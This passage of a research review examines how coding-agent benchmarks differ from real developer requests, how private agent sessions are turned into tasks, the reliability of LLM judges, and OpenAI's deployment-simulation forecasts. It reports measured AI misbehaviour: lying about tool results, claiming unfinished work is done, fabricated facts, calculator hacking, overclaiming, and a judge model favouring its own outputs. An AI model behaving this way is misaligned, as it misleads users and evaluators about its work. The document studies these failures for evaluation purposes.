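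The developers all worked in public repositories and used Entire, a tool that stores logs of agent sessions alongside a project's commits. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and 69% used one agent, Claude Code. Some failures are probably missing, because the log never becomes public if a developer abandons the agent's work entirely. An LLM judge gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If the missing sessions made up a tenth of the total and scored zero, the average would be 65.9.

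The dataset is also changing quickly. The first release, in April 2026, had less than a third as many sessions as September's. Its sessions came from 205 repositories, and 85% used Claude Code. The share of agents' code that ended up in commits was 44.3% in the first release and 59.4% in September's, so figures from the two versions aren't interchangeable.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied users of a VS Code extension that suggests code at the cursor. The extension shows completions from two models and records a vote for the model whose completion the user accepts. In three months it collected 11,604 votes on ten models from 1,642 users. These users worked in 103 programming languages, but they never typed a request. The data are therefore evidence of what developers work on, but not of how they ask for help.

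The JetBrains sessions come from people doing everyday work in a commercial product, which avoids some of these biases. When Slinko and colleagues applied the same labels to long sessions from JetBrains and SWE-chat, bug fixes were the most common request in the JetBrains data, whereas planning and running commands dominated SWE-chat. The labels are rough, as any two of three LLM classifiers agreed on about 76% of them in a sample of 100 sessions. A gap of a few percentage points between a benchmark and one of these records therefore means little.

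### What the benchmarks contain

There are large gaps between coding benchmarks and what developers ask for. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a benchmark of difficult changes to large repositories, almost all of them new features or bug fixes. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) audited all 213 problems in CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, leaving out EDIT-Bench's translated copies, and found that the same two categories dominate.

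| Source | New features and bug fixes (%) |
|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 93.8 |
| CanItEdit | 85.7 |
| EDIT-Bench | 78.7 |
| JetBrains sessions | 44.8 |
| SWE-chat | 24.2 |

The rows use three different sets of labels, so only the broad pattern is reliable. The SWE-chat figure combines "create new code" and "debug". Leaving out the prompts labelled "other" would raise it to 35%, which is still far below the figure for any of the benchmarks.

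Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur compared the programming languages, purposes and application areas in the two editing benchmarks with those in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the problems by purpose and area. It may have misclassified some, but a few errors would hardly affect the largest gaps.

Every CanItEdit problem is in Python, as are 89.8% of those in EDIT-Bench. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur put Python's share of real AI-assisted coding at roughly 20% to 30%. TypeScript, which they describe as the most-used language on GitHub, is absent from both benchmarks. Most of EDIT-Bench's skew toward Python arose during selection, because the code that Chi and colleagues collected from users was 43% Python, 21% JavaScript or TypeScript, 18% PHP and 7% HTML.

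Neither benchmark has any problems about documentation, routine maintenance, build configuration or the automated checks that run when code changes. In AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests, these four categories make up 31.4% of pull requests by people and 19.8% of those by agents. Each benchmark has only two problems about writing tests. EDIT-Bench may lack documentation problems partly because it filters out stylistic edits, such as added comments.

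However, pull requests are an imperfect comparison for these benchmarks, which test edits to code that a developer has open in an editor. Few people would update a build system, for example, by highlighting code and typing an instruction. The 31.4% therefore probably overstates what the benchmarks are missing, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur call their own reference data proxies.

**Application area.** The comparison here is with Copilot Arena.

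| Application area (% of problems or use) | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench | Copilot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backend (server software) | 0 | 13.9 | 26 |
| Frontend (user interfaces) | 0 | 10.2 | 20 |
| Data processing | 7.6 | 12.0 | 15 |
| AI and machine learning | 12.4 | 36.1 | 7 |
| Games | 6.7 | 8.3 | 3 |
| Algorithm design and other | 73.3 | 19.4 | 29 |

EDIT-Bench collected its problems from users, which brought it closer to real use than CanItEdit, whose problems were written by hand. At least 34% of EDIT-Bench's problems would have to change area to match Copilot Arena's mix, compared with at least 53% of CanItEdit's. Algorithm design accounts for 68.6% of CanItEdit and 18% of Copilot Arena. EDIT-Bench still has too much machine learning, with about five times Copilot Arena's share.

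The audit also found flaws in individual problems, which a better mix would not fix. All 40 models tested on EDIT-Bench failed the same 15 of its 108 original problems, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur traced 11 of these failures to the benchmark itself. A model that handled every request correctly would therefore still fail about 10% of the benchmark. One test, for example, expects 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² to equal 5 instead of 7.

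### When does a different mix change the score?

The effect of a mismatched mix on a model's overall score has a simple upper limit:

largest possible change in score = share of requests that would have to change kind × gap between the best and worst success rates

The 40 models tested on EDIT-Bench, for example, solved on average 52.2% of bug fixes and 39.6% of feature additions. If we count only these two kinds of request, fixes make up 34% of EDIT-Bench and 58% of the JetBrains sessions. Moving to the JetBrains mix would raise the average success rate on these requests from 43.9% to 46.9%, so a rather large mismatch in the mix changes the score by only three points.

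Kinds of request that a benchmark lacks are a bigger problem because nobody knows the model's success rate on them. If a model succeeds on 50% of the edits in a benchmark, and 31.4% of real edits are of kinds that the benchmark lacks, its success rate on real edits could be anywhere between 34% and 66%.

Programming language can also affect the score. *SWE-Bench Pro* reports markedly different success rates across languages, with most models generally doing best in Go and Python. A benchmark that is 90% Python may therefore overstate how well models perform for people who work mostly in other languages. But success also varies greatly between repositories. In some, every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while in others some models solved more than 50%. Because there are only a handful of repositories per language, some of the apparent difference between languages may come from the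 repositories themselves.

Matching the shares of bug fixes and features doesn't guarantee a match in difficulty either. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* compares 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks by measuring three properties of the reference solution:

- **Spread** is how widely the change extends across the project's files and directories.
- **Novelty** is the share of changed lines that are additions.
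- **Centrality** combines how many other parts of the project are connected to the affected code, how often developers have recently changed it, and how large and complex it is.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite both consist mainly of bug fixes, but they differ on all three properties. Three benchmarks of new features also differ from one another, partly because their makers defined "feature" differently. FEA-Bench selects changes that add new components, while FeatBench excludes changes that add or delete functions. Across six combinations of model and agent software, successful runs tended to involve changes with lower spread and centrality. A benchmark with the right share of bug fixes could therefore still overestimate how often agents succeed in real use if its fixes are more localised than the ones users need.

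### How developers word their requests

The GitHub issues in SWE-bench and its successors often explain how to reproduce a problem and what should happen instead. A developer asking an agent for the same change may write only "this crashes on empty input—fix it", an example from *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026).

GPT-5.4 labels each request with the kinds of information it contains, using the categories below. The percentages compare real requests from SWE-chat with problems from SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people checked for clarity and fair tests.

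| Information | Real requests (%) | Benchmark problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bug fixes** | | |
| Problem: what goes wrong | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Desired behaviour: what should happen instead | 5.4 | 73.5 |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 8.9 | 66.9 |
| Environment, such as software versions | 3.3 | 25.9 |
| Additional information, such as links | 26.9 | 47.8 |
| **Feature requests** | | |
| Problem: the feature wanted | 99.7 | 100.0 |
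| Motivation: why the user wants it | 8.9 | 96.1 |
| Additional information | 29.6 | 53.4 |

Most real requests (88%) consisted of a problem statement, alone or with additional information, compared with 7% of benchmark problems. Real requests were also mostly casual in style (87%), while benchmark problems were mostly formal (94%).

The 88% describes how people write, but agents also receive prompts written by software. Kim and colleagues took the first request from each of the 5,851 sessions in an earlier snapshot of SWE-chat. Of these, 1,589 asked for new code or debugging. They then removed 871, mostly because an agent or another tool had written the text, which left 718. In 523 of the removed prompts, the text was a plan that Claude Code had drafted and the log had recorded as the user's message.

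Removing machine-written text makes sense for a study of how people write, but agents also receive machine-written plans, which are probably much more detailed than a typical human request. If all 871 removed prompts were detailed, sparse requests would make up only about 40% of all 1,589 prompts. The true share is probably higher, because some of the removed prompts contained little more than a link or a command.

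### Rewriting benchmark problems as real requests

To measure the effect of sparse wording, Kim and colleagues made several versions of the same task. GPT-5.4 divided each problem description into the categories of information without changing the text, then rewrote it in the casual, direct style common in SWE-chat, preserving error messages and other technical details. The researchers left out categories to create versions with less information. The code, reference solution and tests stayed the same.

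This method works only if the original description contains every category. Of 1,229 problems, 302 had such a description, and another 101 qualified after the researchers added details of the test environment. A quality check removed 22, leaving 381 task families (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests). For the main test, the researchers stated only the problem in about three quarters of the tasks and added other information in the rest, to match the most common patterns in SWE-chat.

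Seven models attempted each task three times in its original and its realistic wording, using the same simple agent software.

| Model | Original (% solved) | Realistic (% solved) | Change (points) | Bug fixes only | Features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
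| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model scored lower with realistic wording, by 6.4 points on average. Scores fell by 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests.

To find the cause, Kim and colleagues removed one category of information at a time and retested four of the models. Casual style made no consistent difference when the information stayed the same. Removing additional information, environment details and steps to reproduce a bug lowered success by only 1.8 points in total. Then removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points, a statistically significant drop for all four models. For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered success by 3.4 points on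 average, but only DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a clear drop individually.

Benchmark problems state the desired behaviour far more often than real requests do, which affects the score. They are also far more formal, but formality barely affects it.

How developers spread information across a session seems to matter less. Slinko and colleagues split each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro descriptions into three successive messages that together preserved all the requirements. This about doubled the cost of running the agent but had no stable effect on success across four models. They also inserted questions about the project's code to bring the sessions closer to the JetBrains mix, and success on the coding tasks again showed no stable change. The models answered between 69.8% and 83.0% of the questions correctly, but these answers are scored separately, so the coding score alone would not reveal any weakness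 at explaining code.

### How far the 6.4 points apply

The 6.4-point fall probably overstates how much scores on the full benchmarks would drop if only the wording changed, because all 381 original descriptions contained every category of information and most benchmark problems don't. In the full benchmarks, 73.5% of bug reports state the desired behaviour, compared with 5.4% of real requests. If stating it is worth 8.0 points, this difference would lower success on bug fixes by about 5.4 points (0.681 × 8.0), less than the 9.1 points that Kim and colleagues measured. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the information helps equally in every task.

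*RealSWE* takes difficult tasks from large open-source projects and words them like typical requests from SWE-chat. Both the tasks and the wording come from real sources, but the combination may be rare. Developers may well write short requests for simple changes and longer ones for difficult changes. If so, the experiment exaggerates the harm from sparse wording.

As in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, the tests also check details that the request omits, and nobody can correct a wrong guess. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In real sessions, users often correct the agent. In SWE-chat, they push back after about 46% of prompts. A lower score on the first attempt may therefore mean that the user has to send more messages to get the same final result.

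*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2026) took a similar approach before *RealSWE*. It keeps the underlying repository tasks but rewrites formal issue descriptions as less specific, user-style queries, based on patterns in developers' real interactions. According to Kim and colleagues, its rewriting changes several properties of a description at once, so a lower score could come from missing information, a different style or both. *RealSWE* varies these separately, so it can attribute most of the loss on bug fixes to requests leaving out the desired behaviour. Slinko and colleagues instead criticise *Saving SWE-Bench* for not matching its rewritten tasks to the measured mix of requests from any particular group of users. *RealSWE* does match the information in its requests to SWE-chat, although it inherits that dataset's biases.

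The realistic length for a benchmark request depends on which source it is compared with. The 718 requests from SWE-chat average 1,427 characters, compared with averages of 1,672 to 2,776 for four public benchmarks. First messages in the JetBrains sessions average only 30.7 words. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports a median of 390 characters for a benchmark built from its own engineers' sessions (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Some of this difference comes from comparing averages with medians, because a few long prompts can raise an average a great deal. A benchmark maker who shortened every description to a target length could still remove the wrong information.

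### Do the rankings change?

Models in *RealSWE* ranked in mostly the same order when the prompts were worded realistically. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed first, and the bottom three kept their places. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. But these three models had originally scored within one point of one another, about as much as a model's score varied between runs.

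Kim and colleagues found a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points in MiMo V2.5 Pro's favour relative to Qwen3.7 Plus (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3), counting a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least two of three runs. On the average scores in the table, the shift is only 1.5 points. Seven models also form 21 pairs, so one significant shift among them is weak evidence that realistic wording changes rankings. A buyer could reasonably treat the three models as tied under either wording.

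Copilot Arena's results appear to show a much larger mismatch. Chi and colleagues compared its ranking of models with those from three benchmarks that use fixed sets of problems: LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. The rank correlations were between −0.15 and 0.10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the different users and tasks in Copilot Arena.

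The comparison of Copilot Arena with three coding benchmarks covers at most ten models, several of which were about equally popular with users. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The scoring also differs, since Copilot Arena counts users' choices and the benchmarks don't. Copilot Arena's ranking correlated more strongly (0.62) with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding questions, which is also based on votes, even though those questions aren't much like the work in Copilot Arena. Only 40% of them include any code, and 2.6% involve filling a gap in existing code, which most Copilot Arena users needed. The difference between votes and tests may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

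A better test of the effect of the mix uses only Copilot Arena's own votes. For each of the 45 possible pairs of ten models, Chi and colleagues compared how often one model beat the other on two kinds of work. They counted differences of more than 16.6 percentage points as substantial.

| Kinds of work compared | Pairs with a substantial difference (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Frontend and backend work, algorithm design | 14 |
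| Long context, short context | 8 |
| Filling a gap, continuing from the end | 7 |
| Other languages, Python | 3 |

Some of these 14 differences will be due to chance, because the average pair had at most about 46 votes on algorithm design, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them. The results suggest that too much Python distorts rankings less than it distorts success rates. A Python benchmark may therefore give a useful ranking to a team that writes TypeScript, even if the benchmark's success rates are too high. A team that builds websites has more reason to distrust a ranking based mostly on algorithm problems, such as CanItEdit's. However, these votes were on short completions from models of 2024 and early 2025, and nobody has run the same comparison on today's agents.

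## What is lost when real agent sessions become runnable tasks?

Recorded agent sessions have an advantage over chat logs and commits because they contain work that people actually delegated to an agent. But to turn a session into a runnable task, the benchmark maker needs the files the user had at the start, working versions of the programs the original agent ran, and a way to score the result. Many sessions lack at least one of these.

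Four teams have built benchmarks from private sessions. *ProdCodeBench* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes REAP, a pipeline that starts from Meta developers' conversations with a coding assistant. The team first called the resulting benchmark ProdCodeBench and now calls it Harvest. *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one organisation's logs of OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) uses traffic from an online coding agent. Brueckner and colleagues built K-Bench from scientists' requests.

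| | Harvest | RealClawBench | Trace2Eval | K-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | Tens of thousands of code changes | 76,155 sessions with tools | 20,000 sessions | About 18,000 sessions |
| Tasks | 132 | 281 | 129 | 178 |
| Request | Developer's exact words | Rewritten to stand alone | Distilled from the session | User's exact first message |
| Starting files | Today's code without the developer's change | Rebuilt from the log | Rebuilt from the log, with gaps filled in | User's attachments |
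| Scoring | Automated tests | A program for each task | LLM judge, 11 criteria | Three LLM judges, 8 criteria |

All four give the agent a single request and no user to talk to. Harvest uses only conversations with one developer message, and K-Bench drops everything after the first message. This removes users' corrections and changes of mind, and it can make agents look worse than they would in real use. When Shi and colleagues sent the original request again, with the agent's first attempt still in place, average scores rose in all 19 combinations of model and agent software, by 1.9 to 7.0 points out of 100.

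### Restoring the files and tools

For a small project, a benchmark maker can often download an old version of the code and run it. Jha and colleagues explain that this fails at Meta because code search covers mainly the latest version, command-line tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and some indexes the build system needs expire within weeks. REAP therefore takes the current code and removes the developer's change from it.

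REAP drops a task if later work conflicts with the removal. This probably favours isolated changes over ones that colleagues soon built on. The restored code also lacks any uncommitted edits the developer had made. One developer asked the assistant to "check this file and make it working the same way", and a request like that is hard to follow if the file has changed since. Jha and colleagues plan to record uncommitted edits.

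Because tools keep expiring, Harvest needs new tasks regularly, which makes scores from different versions hard to compare. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 72.2% of the tasks in the earlier version, while its successor, Opus 4.6, solved about 57% to 58% of those in Harvest. The tasks and filters changed between the two, so the lower score doesn't show that the newer model is worse.

Shi and colleagues had no copy of the users' files at all, only what the logs happened to show. Their agents rebuild the starting point in four steps:

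1. **Restore what the log shows.** An agent collects the contents of files that the original agent read or the user pasted. If the session changed a file, the agent restores the earlier version, and it leaves out files that the session created.
2. **Fill the gaps.** A language model writes plausible contents for missing files, using clues such as the names that other files import. Another agent downloads public datasets.
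3. **Rebuild the environment.** If the original agent used a software package without installing it, the package must have been there already, so it goes into the starting environment. A package that the agent installed midway does not.
4. **Replay the session.** Software repeats the original tool calls in order, and a language model scores how well each result agrees with the recorded one, from 0 to 1.

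The average of these scores is the replay score:

replay score = sum of the agreement scores ÷ number of calls scored

If a call scores poorly, agents repair the files or environment and replay the session, usually up to three times. Shi and colleagues tested this on 143 sessions. Ten needed an unsupported platform or hardware, and one assessment was incomplete. The other 132 had a mean replay score of 0.9175, and 119 of them reached at least 0.8.

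The replay scores are good evidence that the method can usually recreate what the original agent saw, but weaker evidence that a different agent will have a fair test. If 39 of 40 calls match perfectly and the last fails because a crucial file is missing, the score is still 0.975. Replay also checks only what the original agent accessed, so a new agent may open a file whose contents a language model invented. Human reviewers accepted 38 of 46 rebuilt sets of files, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that finished tasks occasionally lack core files even after human review.

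K-Bench avoids most of the work of rebuilding an environment. Its users upload their files to a web application, and 70% of the requests came with at least one attachment, so the first message and its attachments supply most of the starting point. A coding agent, by contrast, usually works in a large project that the user never uploads. A language model can also simulate the tools' responses, which avoids rebuilding the environment, but the simulation may be wrong.

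### What automatic scoring leaves out

Lv and colleagues report how many sessions remained after each step.

| Step | Sessions or tasks left |
|---|---|
| Sessions in the logs | 110,170 |
| Keep sessions in which the agent had tools | 76,155 |
| Remove automated messages, such as scheduled jobs | 40,713 |
| Require a clear request of suitable length; remove secrets, duplicates, greetings and continuations of earlier work | 6,995 |
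| Require a final state that a program can check | 5,260 |
| Build candidate tasks | 414 |
| Remove ambiguous, unstable or irreproducible tasks by hand | 281 |

The final count overstates the loss, because much of the drop from 5,260 sessions to 414 tasks comes from a choice about how many tasks to build. Still, the 5,260 were only 6.9% of the sessions with tools.

The requirement for a checkable result removed a quarter of the 6,995 sessions that had passed the quality filter. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 14 models tested, solved 65.8% of the finished tasks. Even if it did equally well on all 5,260 checkable sessions, its success rate on all 6,995 could be between 49% and 74%. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because the removed sessions include some in which the original agent had failed.

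REAP's filters are stricter in some ways. A language model first removes requests that tests can't easily check, such as changes to documentation or a page's appearance. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of its decisions and found that it had rejected 10 of 57 testable requests and accepted 3 of 43 untestable ones, so its mistakes mostly make the benchmark smaller.

Harvest tasks also need a test that fails without the developer's change and passes with it, and deleting unused code rarely produces one. Compared with an earlier arrangement of the same filters, the current one kept about 60% of tasks that delete unused code and 84% of feature requests, but all the fixes to types, builds and code style.

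Finally, the conversation must have led to a change that the developer's colleagues approved. As with commits, this excludes work that developers abandoned. Jha and colleagues say that Harvest's solve rates are probably skewed towards "cleaner, better-specified tasks" and that the rates don't describe production traffic as a whole.

The best models solved only about 58% of these tasks, even though in each case the original assistant produced code that the developer kept. This may be partly because developers wrote some of the final change themselves, so the tests can require more than the prompt asked for. The files may also have changed since the original session, and no developer is there to answer questions. A failure on Harvest therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the developer would have been dissatisfied.

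Automatic scoring also affects the wording of requests. In one RealClawBench task, the agent must write a script for an animated video about the chain rule in calculus. The instruction specifies the file's location, the names of seven scenes, the picture size and a white background. The verifier checks that the script compiles, defines at least six of the scenes, uses the right settings, and contains Chinese text and a formula. It can't check whether a viewer would understand the chain rule. It also requires a standard closing block of code that the published instruction doesn't mention, so a good script could fail.

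Lv and colleagues found that 91.8% of their benchmark's instructions state a constraint, such as a location, format or version, and they present this as a strength. But they measured the instructions after rewriting, so some of the detail may not come from users. Real requests to coding agents, such as those in SWE-chat, are often much vaguer.

Precise requirements can also turn a nearly correct answer into a failure. In another RealClawBench task, the agent must stop an error message from revealing login tokens, run the tests and print a confirmation. The verifier failed some models that fixed the leak but didn't print the confirmation, though a user would probably have been happy with the fix.

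### Relying on judges

K-Bench can keep open-ended requests because nobody has to write a verifier for them. Three LLM judges read a record of each run, open the files it produced, and score the run from 0 to 10 on criteria such as scientific accuracy and honesty. A score of 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. Two of the judges give two of the nine models an average score of at least 8, and the third gives no model an average that high.

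The judges disagree even more about specific failures. They marked runs for overclaiming, which roughly means claiming more than the work supports. The overclaiming rate depends on how many judges have to agree:

| Judges who marked the run for overclaiming | Share of the 1,602 runs |
|---|---|
| At least one | 54.4% |
| At least two | 26.9% |
| All three | 12.9% |

A reader could cite any of these figures as the rate of overclaiming on real scientific requests, but the highest is more than four times the lowest. K-Bench has no human labels to show which is closest to the truth.

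Two of the judges were also among the models tested. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself first, while the other two judges preferred Claude Opus 5. Brueckner and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own work 0.83 points too high, after adjusting for how strictly it scores in general. That is about twice its lead over Opus in the combined ranking, so the order of the two models depends on whether one trusts GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for its own work.

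Trace2Eval compares its judge's scores with human scores. The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 on each of 11 criteria, which cover accuracy, code quality and user experience. On 56 pieces of work, it agreed with the human reference 93.0% of the time on whether a criterion deserved a zero, but such agreement is easy to reach if zeros are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. For the exact grades, the average kappa was 0.14 between the judge and a human and 0.34 between two humans. The judge is less reliable than a person, but people don't agree closely about this kind of quality either.

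LLM judges agree with humans more often when they can see what the agent did. Lv and colleagues compared two versions of an LLM judge with human labels on all 281 RealClawBench tasks. The version that saw only the task, the scoring criteria and the agent's final output agreed with the humans on 31.7% of tasks. The version that also saw tool records and the verifier's results agreed on 81.5%. Some of that gain presumably comes from the verifier's results, which a benchmark like K-Bench can't supply.

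### Matching the shares of each category

Trace2Eval makes the most elaborate attempt to preserve the mix of requests. Of the 20,000 sessions, 14,603 involved code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each of these by task type and technical domain, both at a broad and a fine level, and by usage scenario and user role, using 171 categories in all.

Shi and colleagues first chose 300 candidates. Each category gets a target equal to 300 times its share of the coding sessions. Bug fixing, for example, accounts for 1,046 of the 14,603 sessions, or 7.2%, which gives a target of about 22. The algorithm then repeatedly picks the session that fills the most gaps:

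session's score = sum over its six labels of (places still unfilled ÷ target)

If 11 of the 22 places for bug fixes and 1 of the 4 places for games are taken, a session about fixing a bug in a game gets 0.5 for the bug fix and 0.75 for the game, plus whatever its other four labels add. After each pick, the algorithm updates the counts and rescores the remaining sessions.

An appendix compares the result with the coding sessions and with 1,531 tasks pooled from three versions of SWE-bench. The table shows the share of each set that would have to change category to match the coding sessions.

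| Labels | 300 candidates | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Broad task type | 1.2% | 72.4% |
| Fine task type | 1.9% | 78.8% |
| Usage scenario | 2.2% | 57.2% |
| Broad technical domain | 0.7% | 22.9% |
| Fine technical domain | 2.3% | 53.2% |
| User role | 0.6% | 24.9% |

The candidates match far better than SWE-bench does, which is expected because the algorithm chose them for this purpose. However, the 72.4% overstates the difference, because about half of the coding sessions have no task type and the calculation treats "no label" as a category. Among the labelled sessions, 53.1% are programming tasks, while all SWE-bench tasks are, so only 46.9% of SWE-bench would have to change. The missing labels also make the candidates' 1.2% less informative. It includes 142 candidates with no task type, and nobody knows whether their users wanted the same things as the users in the other unlabelled sessions.

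The second stage reduced the 300 candidates to 129 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 voted five times on whether to keep each candidate, and people decided the close cases. The rules exclude trivial edits, simple lookups, duplicates, unclear requests, and work that depends on private files or services that the researchers can't reproduce. The algorithm still took the category targets into account, but the distances in the table describe the 300 candidates before this screening, so the final tasks may match less well.

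Even if a benchmark matched real use on every label, two problems would remain. As with WildBench, screening out trivial requests can leave the tasks in each category harder than real ones. The labels can also match individually while their combinations differ. Suppose real use is half fixing bugs in websites and half adding features to data software, while a benchmark is half adding features to websites and half fixing bugs in data software. Each label has the same share in both, but they have no kind of task in common. An agent could then fail on 10% of real tasks and 30% of benchmark tasks. Such an extreme mismatch is unlikely when the tasks come from real sessions, but matching each label separately doesn't rule out milder ones.

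RealClawBench shows how a summary figure can hide a mismatch. Lv and colleagues emphasise that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their tasks and the logged sessions is at most 0.0448 on four measures, including 0.0294 for task type. However, a benchmark with a 60/40 mix of two categories has a divergence of only 0.029 from real use with a 40/60 mix. Under the categories they use to compare RealClawBench with other benchmarks, 27.1% of its tasks would have to change category to match the logs, compared with 80.4% for SWE-bench. RealClawBench is therefore much closer to this organisation's use, but the remaining gap is large enough to affect success rates.

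### What outsiders can reproduce

RealClawBench is the most open of the four. Lv and colleagues publish the instructions, files and verifiers after removing private information, so anyone can test a new model or look for faulty tasks. Outsiders can't check whether a rewritten instruction still matches what the employee wanted, because the original logs remain private.

The other three offer less. Jha and colleagues keep Harvest's tasks private but describe the method in enough detail for another company to apply it to its own logs. That company would also need to link conversations to finished code, which Meta does by recording every keystroke in the editor. Shi and colleagues share their categories, scoring rules and some of the prompts, but not the source sessions. Brueckner and colleagues publish their scoring rules and plan to release the scores, which will let outsiders check the statistics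 but not run another model on the same requests.

Each benchmark also draws on a single product, and RealClawBench's users all worked for the organisation that ran it. Lv and colleagues repeated their procedure on 11,638 later sessions and got 34 more tasks. The repeat is a useful check that the method still works on newer logs, but it provides no evidence about users elsewhere.

Outsiders could study the losses by starting from SWE-chat, whose sessions are public, and publishing the rejected sessions along with the finished tasks. Without releasing any logs, companies could report how often the original agent failed in the sessions they kept and in those they dropped. A large difference would show that the filters had changed the failure rate, even if each category still made up the same share of sessions.

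## Do failure rates on public chat prompts predict deployment rates?

WildChat's mix of requests differs from ordinary chatbot use, but its prompts could still give realistic failure rates. OpenAI, which has access to the private conversations, tested this directly in 2026 by comparing several ChatGPT models' failure rates on WildChat prompts with the same models' failure rates in real use. The WildChat rates were off by an average factor of roughly two and a half to three.

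### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use people's conversations with an older model to forecast how often a newer one will misbehave:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest. The part they keep is called a conversation prefix.
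2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. An LLM judge with fixed instructions labels each reply for the known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judge labels the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

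Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to draft a cover letter and then to add up some sales figures. The prefix might end with the second request. GPT-5.4 would then write its own answer, and the judge would check it for problems such as claiming to have looked something up.

Unlike most seeded benchmarks, the method doesn't select prompts for difficulty or rewrite them. It tests only one reply per conversation, so it can't measure failures that build up over a long session. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

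Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, sexual content and help with violent crime. The other nine include inventing facts, misstating what a tool returned and claiming to have finished unfinished work. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge, and it also read the tested model's reasoning when checking for dishonesty and similar problems.

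The real conversations were about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, enterprise customers, software that calls the models directly, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The deployment rates below therefore apply only to this part of ChatGPT's traffic.

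### Forecasts from private conversations

The forecasts from OpenAI's own data show how well the method works under good conditions. Williams and colleagues measure accuracy by multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 in 100,000 both have an error of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across the forecasts for GPT-5 models, with the largest errors roughly ten times as big.

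The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2, for comparison.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Error | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 88.7 |
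| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 267.7 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 11.0 |

The simulation was most useful for predicting lies about tools, which were three times as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2. Across all 20 categories, its average score was no better than that of assuming the rates would stay the same, though it came closer in 11 of them. Many rates barely changed, which made that assumption hard to improve on. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation came closer in eight of those.

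The track record of real forecasts is short. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues registered them before the release and revised them afterwards, but before anyone on the team had looked at the actual rates. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect. OpenAI had also published estimates for GPT-5.5, but it then changed its methods too much to check them fairly, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

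### Replacing private conversations with WildChat

OpenAI's researchers tested whether outsiders could use the same method by replacing the private conversations with WildChat. They published two analyses that overlap but cover different sets of models and categories, one by Sheahan and Carroll in June 2026 and a paper by Williams and colleagues in July.

| | Sheahan and Carroll, June | Williams and colleagues, July |
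|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |
| Categories | 19 | 20 |
| WildChat conversations per model | About 100,000 | 100,000 |
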